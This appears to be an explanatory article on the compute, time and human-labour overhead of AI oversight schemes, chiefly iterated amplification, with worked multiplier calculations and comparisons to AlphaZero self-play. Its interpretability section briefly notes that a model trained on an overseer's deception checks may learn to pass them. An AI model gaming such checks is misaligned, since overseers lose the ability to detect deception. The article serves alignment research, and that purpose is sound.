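# The extra compute and time needed to train AI with debate, amplification, adversarial training and other oversight schemes

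## What a training overhead is and how it is counted

The training overhead of an oversight scheme is the extra computation, time or human labour it needs compared with ordinary training that reaches the same performance. In ordinary training, developers adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs score well against some standard. The first stage teaches the model to predict text. Post-training covers everything after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This works as long as a person or a program can tell a good result from a bad one. For work that people cannot judge unaided, such as a long research project, AI safety researchers have proposed schemes that add helper models, an opponent, an attacker or inspections of the model's internals.

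In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed whether anyone would accept that overhead. He defined training competitiveness as whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

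Hubinger's definition sets no fixed limit on overhead, because the acceptable amount depends on the developer's lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and an ordinary training run takes four months. A scheme that doubles the length of the run uses up four months of the lead. One that triples it uses up eight, and the rival finishes first. A developer a year ahead could use either scheme and still finish first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had set a stricter standard, under which aligned training should carry no drawback in cost or performance. Read literally, that rules out almost any scheme that adds work without also making the model better. Hubinger's looser definition is more useful here. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the idea under the name "implementation competitiveness" and ties it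 to the alignment tax, a common term for whatever extra it takes to make a system aligned.

### The schemes

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions and putting those to copies of the current model. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. This step is called distillation, a general term for training one model to produce directly what a slower, larger process produces. The improved model becomes the helper, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on small problems.

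Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from human judgments which results are good, and an agent is trained to earn reward from that model. When the results are too hard for a person to judge, agents trained the same way on easier tasks help. To judge a novel, for instance, the person might rely on an agent that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop.

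In debate, one model argues for an answer and another, often a copy of the first, argues against it. A weaker judge, human or machine, decides which one wins, and both models are trained to win.

Adversarial training searches for inputs on which the current model fails and trains the model on them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed experiments on language models in which each round ran an automated attack on 200 training examples and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked.

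An interpretability check inspects the model's internal computations during training, and the result can stop or change the run. Hubinger describes some versions in which an overseer looks for deception at intervals and the developer can discard a model that fails. In others, the overseer's judgment is used in training, so the model learns to pass.

### Operations, time and people

Discussions of training overhead often conflate four quantities that can change independently. Operations are the multiplications and additions that the chips perform. Wall-clock time is how long the training run takes on the machines, and calendar time is how long the whole project takes, including human work and restarts. Human hours are the time people spend writing, judging and inspecting.

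In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the training overhead of amplification depended heavily on whether it was counted in computation, wall-clock time or expert input. They trained a model on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, once by amplification and once by ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers. Amplification needed about twice the computation per question and modestly more training steps, so its total computation was more than double that of supervised learning. The runs still took the same wall-clock time because a parallel worker generated the training data. The overhead in expert input was strongly negative. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification called on the expert, here a hand-written program, between 6,000 and 24,000 times depending on the task. This saving may not carry over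 to realistic tasks, which Christiano and colleagues expected to need many more expert examples.

Using more chips can keep extra operations from lengthening a training run only if the added work can run in parallel. Work that must wait for an earlier result lengthens the run however many chips the developer owns. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs beyond about nine months are uneconomic. A scheme that doubles the length of a six-month run by adding serial work would exceed that limit, but a developer with enough chips could double the operations in parallel without lengthening the run.

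Calendar time includes a lot of work that uses no compute. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by one of the people who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, lists the steps: collecting prompts, demonstrations and comparisons; training a reward model; reinforcement learning; and human evaluation. These steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, once the team could reuse data and code. The essay's rough guess is that the total cost was 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and that most of this cost does not depend on the model's size.

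Delay can matter more than money. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates competing on date from competing on cost or performance, and imagines a race in which the first very capable system gives a decisive advantage. A project in that race still loses if its system arrives 100 days late, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. In a slow economic competition, the same delay would matter little.

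### Forward passes and the overhead multiplier

Operations are usually counted in forward passes, because the number of passes does not depend on the size of the model or the make of the chip. A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce the error.

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work in both the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its matrix of parameters, which takes two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. In the backward pass, the layer needs two products of the same size, one for the correction to its own parameters and one for the error signal for its inputs, which the layer below needs for its own correction. The backward pass therefore takes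 four operations per parameter per token, so a full training step takes six, or about three times as much compute as a forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives this six-operation rule of thumb.

Counting a training step as three forward passes is an approximation. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the backward pass takes between one and three times as much compute as the forward pass, depending on the network, and close to two times as much for deep networks that process many examples at a time. Developers who save memory by discarding intermediate results must recompute them, which pushes a step towards four passes. Very long inputs add operations that the count per parameter misses, but they increase the forward and backward passes in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the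 same. The unit also measures arithmetic, not time. When a model generates text one token at a time, moving data in and out of memory limits the speed, so helper calls can occupy chips for longer than their operation count suggests.

The overhead multiplier is the compute a scheme uses divided by the compute ordinary training uses to reach the same performance, so a multiplier of 2 means twice the compute. Small choices of procedure can affect the multiplier more than the choice of scheme. Suppose a scheme makes four helper calls before every training step, each as long as the training example. An ordinary step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes, so the step now takes 4 + 3 = 7, a multiplier of about 2.3. If the developer trains on each helper-made example ten times, the four calls are spread over ten steps and the multiplier falls to 3.4 / 3, or about 1.13.

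Careless counting can also shift the figure. A standard form of adversarial training for image classifiers takes ten attack steps to find a harmful change to each image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts the compute for T attack steps at T + 1 times that of ordinary training, or 11 times for T = 10. This treats an attack step as a full training step, which takes as much compute as three forward passes. An attack step takes only as much as two, because it doesn't compute corrections to the parameters. Ten attack steps and one training step therefore take 23 passes, or 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts 27 passes, or 9 times, because its training objective also compares the model's output on the clean image with its output on the attacked one, which adds four passes.

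These figures all measure compute per step, but the overhead multiplier for a whole run also depends on the number of steps. If a model needs nine times the compute per step and three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy, the multiplier is 27. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore calls T + 1 a lower bound for the whole of training. A scheme may also apply to only one phase of the run, and a large multiplier on a phase that uses little compute adds little to the total.

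Researchers designed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling for tasks on which ordinary training has no reliable signal to learn from. On these tasks, ordinary training never reaches the target performance however much compute it uses, so there is no baseline to divide by and the multiplier is undefined. Experimenters therefore measure overheads on tasks with known answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, and applying the results to harder tasks is extrapolation.

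### What "constant factor" means

A scheme has a constant-factor overhead if its multiplier stays below a single fixed number for every model size, task difficulty and recursion depth. A multiplier of 2 measured on one model at one difficulty does not establish this, because the multiplier could still grow with larger models, harder tasks or deeper recursion.

A constant overhead can still be large. Suppose one scheme always takes 10 times as much compute as ordinary training, while another has a multiplier of 1.1 for a single level of recursion, which grows by a further 10 per cent with each level. The second scheme takes less compute up to 24 levels, but at 50 levels it takes about 117 times as much as ordinary training. A constant overhead can also rise with the number of levels, as long as it stays below a fixed limit. If each additional level of helpers takes half as much compute as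 the level above it, the multiplier rises with each level (1.5, 1.75, 1.875) but never reaches 2.

An overhead can grow with model size if, for example, failures take longer to find in a larger model. It can grow with task difficulty if harder questions need longer debates or more hours from the judge. Recursion depth, the number of levels of subquestions or helpers below the top task, is the biggest concern of the three because the work can multiply at each level. Splitting every question into three gives 9 questions at the bottom of a tree two levels deep and 59,049 at the bottom of one ten levels deep. Iterated amplification avoids the full tree only if a single call to the trained model can replace all the work below it.

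### The burden exponent

For growth with model size there is a simple test. Canale defines the alignment burden as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target, and models it as a power law:

B(N) = a·N^α

Here a sets the scale of the burden, and α, the burden exponent, sets how fast it grows. If the developer's budget is proportional to N, the burden's share of the budget is proportional to N^(α−1). For example, if a model with a burden of 10 units and a budget of 100 grows a hundredfold, the budget becomes 10,000.

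| Exponent α | Burden after hundredfold growth | Share of budget, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10% → 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% → 10% |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 10% → 100% |

The burden's share of the budget shrinks if the exponent is below 1, stays level at 1, and grows above 1. If the budget is the cost of ordinary training and the burden is added to it, the multiplier is one plus the share, which gives 1.01, 1.10 and 2 in the three rows. Another hundredfold growth would raise the last of these to 11. With task difficulty and recursion depth held fixed, a constant-factor overhead therefore requires an exponent of 1 or less. A cost that does not depend on model size, as most of InstructGPT's reportedly did not, has an exponent of 0, so its share shrinks fastest.

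If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold exponent is β instead of 1. Developers who follow the compute-optimal recipe, which increases training text in proportion to the number of parameters, spend operations in proportion to N². An overhead with exponent 1.5 then falls from 10 per cent of the budget to 1 per cent over the same hundredfold growth in N.

A fitted exponent also applies only to a particular risk, method and target. Canale's estimate of 0.60 for one kind of adversarial training, for example, does not apply to debate. A single exponent can also mislead when the burden has several parts. Canale proves that if the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit on small models underestimates the growth at large sizes. Suppose the burden is 9·N^0.5 + N^1.5 and the budget is 100·N. The burden takes up 10 per cent of the budget at N = 1 and 6 per cent at N = 10, which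 corresponds to a fitted exponent of about 0.8. Its share then rises to 11 per cent at N = 100 and 32 per cent at N = 1,000, and continues to grow.

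## Does distillation keep the cost of iterated amplification a constant factor?

Distillation keeps the compute for each training example in iterated amplification within a fixed multiple of ordinary training, however many levels of subquestions there are. It is less clear whether the compute for a whole training run stays within a fixed multiple, because the total also depends on how many examples the model needs at each level and how many errors pass from one level to the next. Experiments give only partial evidence on both.

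### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the model in training X and the human expert H. H asks copies of X k subquestions, one at a time, seeing each answer before choosing the next subquestion, and then writes the final answer. The value of k stays the same throughout training.

Doing this by hand for every training example would take far too much human time. A second model, H', therefore learns to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining subanswers. Four processes run in parallel:

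1. H answers a small sample of questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H' trains on these records to predict what H will ask and conclude.
3. H' takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with help from X. Each one yields a label, the answer that X should learn to give to that question.
4. X trains on the labels by ordinary supervised learning.

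H must answer questions throughout the run, because X's subanswers change as X improves and H' needs fresh examples of how H responds to them. Hubinger describes a variant without a separate H', in which the model takes the human's place either for a fixed fraction of the questions or more often when it is confident.

Wildcard search, one of the tasks in the experiments, shows how X gets from easy questions to hard ones. X receives a table that gives each string of six binary digits a value of −1, 0 or 1, and a pattern such as `0**1**`, in which an asterisk matches either digit. It must add up the values of all matching strings. H replaces the first asterisk with 0 and then with 1, asks for the two sums and adds them. At first X answers at random, so H can only solve patterns with one asterisk, where both sums are single entries in the table. Once X has learned those, H can solve patterns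 with two asterisks, and so on up to six.

### Why a label takes k calls instead of k^d

If each question has k subquestions and a full tree is d levels deep, the bottom level holds k^d questions. With k = 10 and d = 6, one answer takes a million calls at the bottom and about 111,000 on the levels in between. Christiano and Dario Amodei note in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account of the same work, that piecing the toy tasks together by hand would take exponential effort.

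With distillation, H' only has to make the first split, because X answers the resulting subquestions directly. By the time H' works on questions six levels deep, X has trained on questions five levels deep and answers each of them in one call, so a label for a six-level question takes ten calls to X. Once X has trained on enough of these labels, it can answer six-level questions in one call too, and a label for a seven-level question also takes ten.

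X needs labels at every level. If it needs N labels at each of d levels, and each label takes k calls, the run takes N·d·k calls, which grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. With a million labels per level and k = 10, six levels take 60 million calls. Training on each label ten times, at three forward passes each time, adds 180 million passes. Leaving out the calls to H', the whole run uses about as much compute as answering 216 top-level questions with full trees, so it saves compute only if X goes on to answer more questions than that. The saving also depends on how many questions the trained model later answers in *MENTOR* (2025), which covers training small models to use tools by imitating a large one.

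### What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues used five tasks, each requiring X to consult a set of up to 128 facts. Besides wildcard search, the tasks were to apply a permutation of 64 elements up to 63 times in a row, evaluate a variable in a list of 64 linked definitions, find the distance between two points in a graph, and find the label of a point's tree in a forest. Problems started at size 8 and grew towards 64 each time X matched at least 85 per cent of its training labels. The supervised baseline models needed a similar progression to learn the tasks in reasonable time.

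X learned all five tasks, and the number of calls to H varied between them:

| Task | Calls to H |
|---|---|
| Linked definitions | 6,000 |
| Permutation powers | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Tree labels | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Even the 24,000 calls for shortest path are at most about 0.25% of the number of correct examples that supervised learning needed. In these tasks, learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it, and Christiano and colleagues expect this to be true of realistic tasks too.

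The tasks were favourable in at least two ways. H was a program that split questions by fixed rules, so H' had an easy pattern to learn. To imitate a person's less regular choices, H' might have to be a capable language model, and the time people would need to supply examples would separately limit the schedule. The experimenters also chose the mix of training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear as a training question itself. For a realistic task, the developer would have to construct such a mix.

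X also trained an order of magnitude faster because it reused work. It processed each set of facts once, with six network layers, and then used three further layers to answer all the questions and subquestions about those facts. This works when all subquestions concern the same material, but X has to process any new document or set of search results that a subquestion requires.

### Counting the calls

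The estimate that amplification takes about twice the computation per question comes from a footnote. To make one label, the system calls both X and H' between 3 and 10 times, and X trains on each label about 10 times before the system discards it. If c is the number of forward passes needed to make a label, r the number of times X trains on it, and s the number of training steps relative to ordinary training, the overhead multiplier is

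M = s × (1 + c/(3r))

The 3 is the cost of an ordinary training step in forward passes. Taking H' to be as expensive to run as X, and setting s to 1, gives these values:

| | 3 calls to each model | 10 calls to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes to make one label | 6 | 20 |
| Multiplier if X trains on each label 10 times | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier if X trains on each label once | 3 | 7.7 |

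Christiano and colleagues estimate a multiplier of roughly 2 because they assume that making a label takes about as long as training on it ten times. That is plausible, since generating text is slower than its operation count suggests. Neither count includes training H' or the extra training steps that amplification needed. If the run needs 20 per cent more steps, a multiplier of 2 becomes 2.4.

Much therefore depends on reusing labels, and some evidence suggests that heavy reuse is safe. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small models on answers the models had produced themselves. They varied the number of answers from 10,000 to a million but kept the total amount of training the same, so models with fewer answers saw each one more often. For models already more than 98 per cent accurate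 on the new problems, the number of answers made no clear difference. The problems were additions of 11-digit numbers, which are very different from open-ended work.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, advocates of iterated amplification said they aimed for an overhead of about 10 per cent, and conceded that the best version in 2020 was not competitive. By the formula, X must train on each label 20 to 67 times to keep the overhead to 10 per cent. Alternatively, X could use amplified labels for only 15 to 50 per cent of its training steps and, in the rest, learn from a signal that takes less compute to produce. One comment suggests doing this in reinforcement learning by applying the compute-intensive judgment to only a minority of the model's attempts.

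### The argument for a constant factor

Recursion depth does not appear in the formula, and this is the core of the case that amplification has a constant-factor overhead. The case needs four premises:

1. Each label takes a fixed number of calls.
2. A call costs a fixed fraction of a training step.
3. The number of labels does not grow with recursion depth.
4. Each level loses little accuracy.

The number of calls per label, k, is fixed by design, but harder questions may need more subquestions. A developer can usually add depth instead of breadth. For example, splitting a question with 100 parts into ten groups of ten takes ten calls per label and one more level. This fails if the final judgment requires all 100 details at once, because summaries of the groups would lose details that matter. In that case k has to grow with difficulty.

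A small k can also make each round less useful. Christiano and colleagues point out that the help from subquestions does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from them. But at 10 per cent per round, X needs eight rounds to become twice as good, so the number of training steps rises even though the calls per label stay the same.

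### What a call costs

Model size cancels out of c, the compute for a call relative to a training step, but text length doesn't, because a language model's compute is proportional to the amount of text it reads and writes. If each subanswer is ten times as long as the final answer X trains on, c rises tenfold and the multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 become 3 and 7.7, the same as if X used each label only once.

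Distillation can also shorten a model's answers. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned partly from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Running the teacher added a little computation to each update, but the small model learned the teacher's more concise reasoning, and after the initial stage each step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

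The split between generating and training varies across real training loops. *ReSAIL* (2026) covers an agent that trains repeatedly on its own attempts at ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The first cycle used 4.33 GPU-hours, including 1.53 for generating responses, 0.33 for scoring them and 0.91 for updating the model. The remaining 1.56 went to work such as switching between models, synchronising them and waiting, which a count of forward passes leaves out. Choosing which steps to train on reduced the updating time to 0.24 hours, but the total fell only to 4.08. In *SCoder* (2025), a small model learned over several rounds to write training data for coding models, at an estimated total cost of about $264. Updating the model was the main expense, and generating and scoring the data cost comparatively little.

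The multiplier also depends on the baseline. In 2018 the comparison was supervised learning from ready-made answers, but post-training now often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate answers anyway. A typical update in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The total is equivalent to five forward passes if the backward pass counts as two and generating the answer as one. If an amplified team then scores the answer with 6 to 20 calls, the multiplier is between 2.2 and 5, compared with 3 to 7.7 for labels that X uses once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility that laboratories will use far more inference during training, up to a form of iterated distillation and amplification. The more inference ordinary training already includes, the smaller the proportion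 that amplification adds.

### Labels at every level

The premise that the number of labels does not grow with depth is not literally true, since X needs some labels at each level. For example, Lee and colleagues first trained a 14-million-parameter model on two million correct examples of addition with up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. In each later round, the model labelled 50,000 problems that were one digit longer than before, then trained for 1,500 steps on the enlarged dataset. It reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits.

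Going from 16 to 100 digits one at a time takes 84 rounds, with a total of 4.2 million self-made labels and 126,000 training steps, against 10,000 steps for the initial training. Compute therefore grew at least in proportion to difficulty. Training also takes longer because the rounds have to run one after another. The method relies on the model's ability to answer problems slightly harder than those it has trained on. It uses no H and no subquestions, so the experiment is evidence about repeated distillation but not about splitting questions.

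The compute for amplification can grow in proportion to depth and still be a constant multiple of the compute for ordinary training, if both grow equally fast. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the supervised baseline also had to work its way up from small problems, so much of the compute for reaching larger problems was common to both methods. Amplification compares less well if ordinary training can skip levels, for instance by learning the hardest questions directly from correct answers. It also has to cover every kind of subquestion, including those nobody would ask for their own sake.

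The number of rounds can grow more slowly than depth. Lee and colleagues found that their model's reach beyond its training data increased over successive rounds, so they let it take on several new lengths at once. Going from 5-digit to 10-digit factors in multiplication then took 19 rounds instead of 41. If a model's reach grows by 10 per cent per round, it needs 20 rounds to get from 16 digits to 100, and the number of rounds rises only with the logarithm of the length. The reach of pretrained models with one and three billion parameters accelerated faster than that of the small model. However, the researchers chose which lengths to add by checking accuracy against the true answers, which a developer cannot do on tasks without known answers.

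Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* points out that copying abilities a model gained from reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did, which is another reason to expect labels to take only modest compute. If this carries over to amplification, training X to imitate the amplified system should take a small part of the compute for each level. But the evidence comes from copying finished models, whereas in amplification the system that X copies keeps changing.

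### How errors compound

If X loses 1 per cent of its accuracy at each level, it has 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, of its original accuracy after ten levels. Accuracy falls faster if a label depends on several subanswers. With three subanswers that must all be right, 99 per cent accuracy at one level becomes 97 per cent at the next, and then 91, 76 and 44 per cent. A full tree would lose accuracy at the same rate, so distillation can avoid the tree's computation and still have its errors.

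Christiano and colleagues saw small losses of both kinds in the permutation task. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was at the depth below. X still learned the task, partly because questions of every depth stayed in the training mix and it could keep improving on the shallow ones. But the task has only five depths, and losing 1 per cent at each would still leave about 95 per cent accuracy, so the experiment cannot show what happens at 20 or 50 levels.

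Lee and colleagues repeated self-labelling until it failed. Without filtering, accuracy on addition written in the usual digit order collapsed after a few rounds, as wrong labels produced a worse model, which then produced more wrong labels. They call this an error avalanche. When they deliberately added wrong labels to the training data, the model tolerated them up to a threshold and then failed. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after 5.

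Majority voting is the obvious way to reduce these errors, but it should work only if X's error rate starts below some threshold. If a label needs ten correct subanswers and X gets 0.1 per cent of subquestions wrong, about 1 per cent of labels are wrong. If the system makes three labels independently and keeps the majority answer, the result is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, even if wrong labels always agree with each other. This is below the starting error rate, so three votes are enough at any depth as long as distillation adds less than 0.07 percentage points of error per level. If X instead starts with 1 per cent of subquestions wrong, the majority label is wrong 2.6 per cent of the time, and the next two levels raise this to 13 and then 86 per cent.

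Taking three votes triples the number of calls and raises the multipliers from 1.2 and 1.7 to 1.6 and 3, which are still constant factors. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues therefore trained five separate models for multiplication and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. On 5-digit by 6-digit problems, the models were right 31 per cent of the time on average, while 93.3 per cent of the answers that passed the vote were right. With voting and a check on answer length, the models reached near-perfect accuracy on 9-digit by 9-digit problems after 31 rounds. Without filtering, accuracy on 6-digit by 6-digit problems was 13.7 per cent after seven rounds.

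Training five models takes five times as much compute as training one, and the vote also discards many answers. The models' average accuracy was 31 per cent, so four or more of the five can have been right on at most 39 per cent of the problems, and no more than about 42 per cent of the problems can have passed the vote. Each surviving label therefore took at least 12 calls. Filters that need less compute sometimes work. Wrong answers to long additions are often too short, and discarding short answers kept accuracy above 98 per cent on additions of up to 70 digits, starting from 10. For paths through mazes, a program that checked each move did about as well as a vote among three models. Fewer such filters exist for the tasks amplification is meant for, in which people have no way to check an answer.

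Voting cannot help if one call to X does too little computation. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computation to produce an answer of a given length, while the tree that the call replaces grows tenfold with each level. X can keep up only by finding a more efficient algorithm, and one exists for each of the toy tasks. Hubinger treats compressing the tree in this way as necessary for training competitiveness, and notes that the model is sure to match the full tree only with unlimited data, model size and training time. Where no efficient algorithm exists, X has to become larger or write out more of its reasoning, and the overhead can then grow with depth. For example, Lee and colleagues found that self-labelling fails on multiplication unless the model writes out intermediate steps, and the number of steps grows with the number of digits.

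### Language models trained on their own answers

Several groups have since trained language models on answers produced by decomposition or search, but none has measured the overhead of deep recursion. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to split up long tasks and call itself on the parts. Its performance improved substantially, but its training examples came from a much larger model in the same family. This was a single step of distillation from a stronger teacher, so it leaves open whether a model can improve level by level by training on its own labels.

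*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) came closer to that. Its models broke hard problems into progressively simpler variants and learned from these by reinforcement learning. Without human feedback, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 1 to 82 per cent on undergraduate integration problems. Anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, so a wrong answer at one level need not cause errors at the next. Most candidate tasks for amplification lack this advantage.

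Deep Cogito also calls the training method for its commercial models iterated distillation and amplification. In *Cogito v1 Preview*, which introduced open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the company said it had used a fraction of the usual post-training compute. The second-generation models search for good answers and then train on what the search found, according to AI News' *deep cogito v2 open source ai hones its reasoning skills*. Search takes the place of the human and the subquestions. All of the company's models, including experiments, cost less than $3.5 million in total. That shows the method is affordable at this scale, but calculating a multiplier would also require the cost of reaching the same performance by ordinary training.

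## Serial dependence and wall-clock delay in repeated amplify-and-distill training

The parallel worker in the 2018 amplification experiments kept the extra compute from lengthening the runs. But extra machines do not speed up a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before it.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on n machines and the rest must run in order, the speed-up is

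S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, 10 machines make the job 5.3 times faster, 100 machines 9.2 times and 1,000 machines 9.9 times. The speedup can't exceed ten times, because the serial 10 per cent takes as long as it did on one machine.

Suppose an ordinary training run takes 100 days and all of its work can run in parallel. A scheme that adds the same amount of parallel work takes 200 days on the original machines, or 100 days on twice as many. A scheme that instead adds 100 days of steps that must run one after another also takes 200 days on the original machines. Doubling the machines cuts this to 150 days, and no number of machines brings it below 100.

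Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but developers often use extra machines to do more work. In amplification, they could make more labels for each update to the model, which might improve the update but would not shorten the chain.

### Where amplification has to wait

Making a single label can require several calls to X in sequence, since H sees each subanswer before choosing the next subquestion. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies of X don't need to run in parallel, so amplification can handle tasks that are hard to divide among simultaneous workers, though running the copies in sequence takes longer. In wildcard search, the two sums are independent, so two copies of X could compute them at once. In the permutation task, H asks where an element ends up after half the applications, then where that result ends up after the other half, so it needs the first answer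 before it can ask the second question. Each call to a language model is also sequential, because the model writes one token at a time.

Waiting for the latest model creates another chain of dependent steps. In the strictest version of amplification, every update to the model X uses labels that the current X helped to make, so every update must wait for at least one complete label.

Recursion depth also adds serial steps, because X learns one level after another. The number of levels depends on how H splits questions. In the permutation task, halving the number of applications at each split takes X from single applications to 63 in five levels. Removing one application at a time would take 62 levels.

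Waits are longest when a finished model has to judge or help train its successor. If each generation takes four months to train and one month to test, five generations take 25 months. The delay counts as overhead only if the scheme needs more generations than the developer would have trained anyway.

### A 69-day example

Suppose a label takes ten sequential calls of ten minutes each, or 100 minutes. If a run has 1,000 updates and each waits for fresh labels, the waiting adds up to 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. More machines could produce thousands of labels in the same 100 minutes, but they would not shorten the wait.

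This delay can be much larger than the increase in compute suggests. An ordinary reinforcement learning update takes about as much compute as five forward passes, so ten extra calls roughly triple the compute. But if ordinary training waits for one ten-minute answer per update, its 1,000 updates take about seven days, and the ten-call chain makes the run about ten times as long.

The developer can shorten the run by asking independent subquestions at the same time. If all ten are independent, the waiting time falls to seven days. Using each batch of labels for ten updates also cuts it to seven days, because the run then waits only 100 times, but most of those updates use labels from an older version of X.

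Overlapping labeling and training shortens the run further. Some machines make labels continuously while others train on whichever labels are ready. If an update takes five minutes, the run takes about 3.5 days. However, X goes through 20 updates in the time it takes to make a label, so each label is 20 updates out of date when training begins to use it. This lag is called staleness. If updates take only one minute, the run takes 17 hours, but the labels are 100 updates old.

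In amplification, a stale label can contain mistakes that X has since stopped making. If labels are 20 updates old, X's progress at each depth reaches the next depth about 20 updates late. Over ten depths, this delay totals roughly 200 updates, a fifth of the example run. Christiano and colleagues made their labels with an average of X's parameters over about 1,000 batches. They found that this did not materially slow learning, and early experiments suggested that it made training more stable. This is encouraging for overlapping, although those tasks were shallow.

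### Self-play in board games

The best-documented example of this kind of training is expert iteration, a method for training game-playing programs. A search algorithm uses a neural network to look ahead from a position and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The network is then trained to predict the moves found by the search, and the improved network guides the next search. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. Christiano and colleagues describe their amplification method as very similar, except that it has no outside check like the rules that determine who wins a game.

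DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned in this way by playing against themselves. The figures below for AlphaGo Zero come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), and those for AlphaZero come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

| Run | Search steps per move | Self-play games | Updates | Training time |
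|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 1,600 | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 1,600 | 29 million | 3.1 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 800 | 44 million | 700,000 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 800 | 24 million | 700,000 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 800 | 21 million | 700,000 | 34 hours |

AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to play the games, and only 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The Go run took 34 hours, so self-play used 170,000 chip-hours. With 64 chips playing the games, the run would have taken about 111 days. Only developers with enough machines can shorten training this way. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, used 2,000 GPUs to train a superhuman Go program, and describes the original's compute as unattainable for most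 researchers.

Extra chips could not shorten the chains of dependent steps within a game. AlphaGo Zero's network evaluated positions in batches of eight, so a search of 1,600 steps needed at least 200 rounds of evaluation, which took about 0.4 seconds in total. AlphaZero took 0.2 seconds per move in Go, so a game of 200 moves lasted about 40 seconds. If each of its 700,000 updates had waited for a new game, the waits would have totaled 324 days. Because play and training overlapped, the network went through about 230 updates during each game.

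AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games, about a tenth of all the games in its three-day run. The oldest of these games were about seven hours and 70,000 updates out of date.

AlphaGo Zero also tested its network after every 1,000 updates, in 400 games against the best version so far. If the new network won more than 55 per cent, it replaced the best version in self-play. Over the three-day run, the tests took about 6 per cent as many games as self-play. They ran alongside training and self-play, so they delayed the use of better networks but didn't interrupt training. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network for self-play. It beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 games out of 100, but it also trained on batches twice as large, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the test.

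Delay is easier to handle in self-play than in amplification with language models. The 100-minute label in the example takes 150 times as long as a 40-second game. Old data may also do less harm in self-play, because the network learns to imitate the search, and a search by a slightly older network can still choose better moves than the current network does without search. The same reasoning applies to amplification when X learns by imitation, but less well when X learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model itself produced.

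### Asynchronous reinforcement learning for language models

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the machines generate a batch of answers, wait for the last one to finish, and then train. Conference slides for *AReaL*, a training system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours. Most of the GPUs then sit idle for almost two hours. An asynchronous system keeps generating and training at the same time, so some of the answers it trains on come from older versions of the model.

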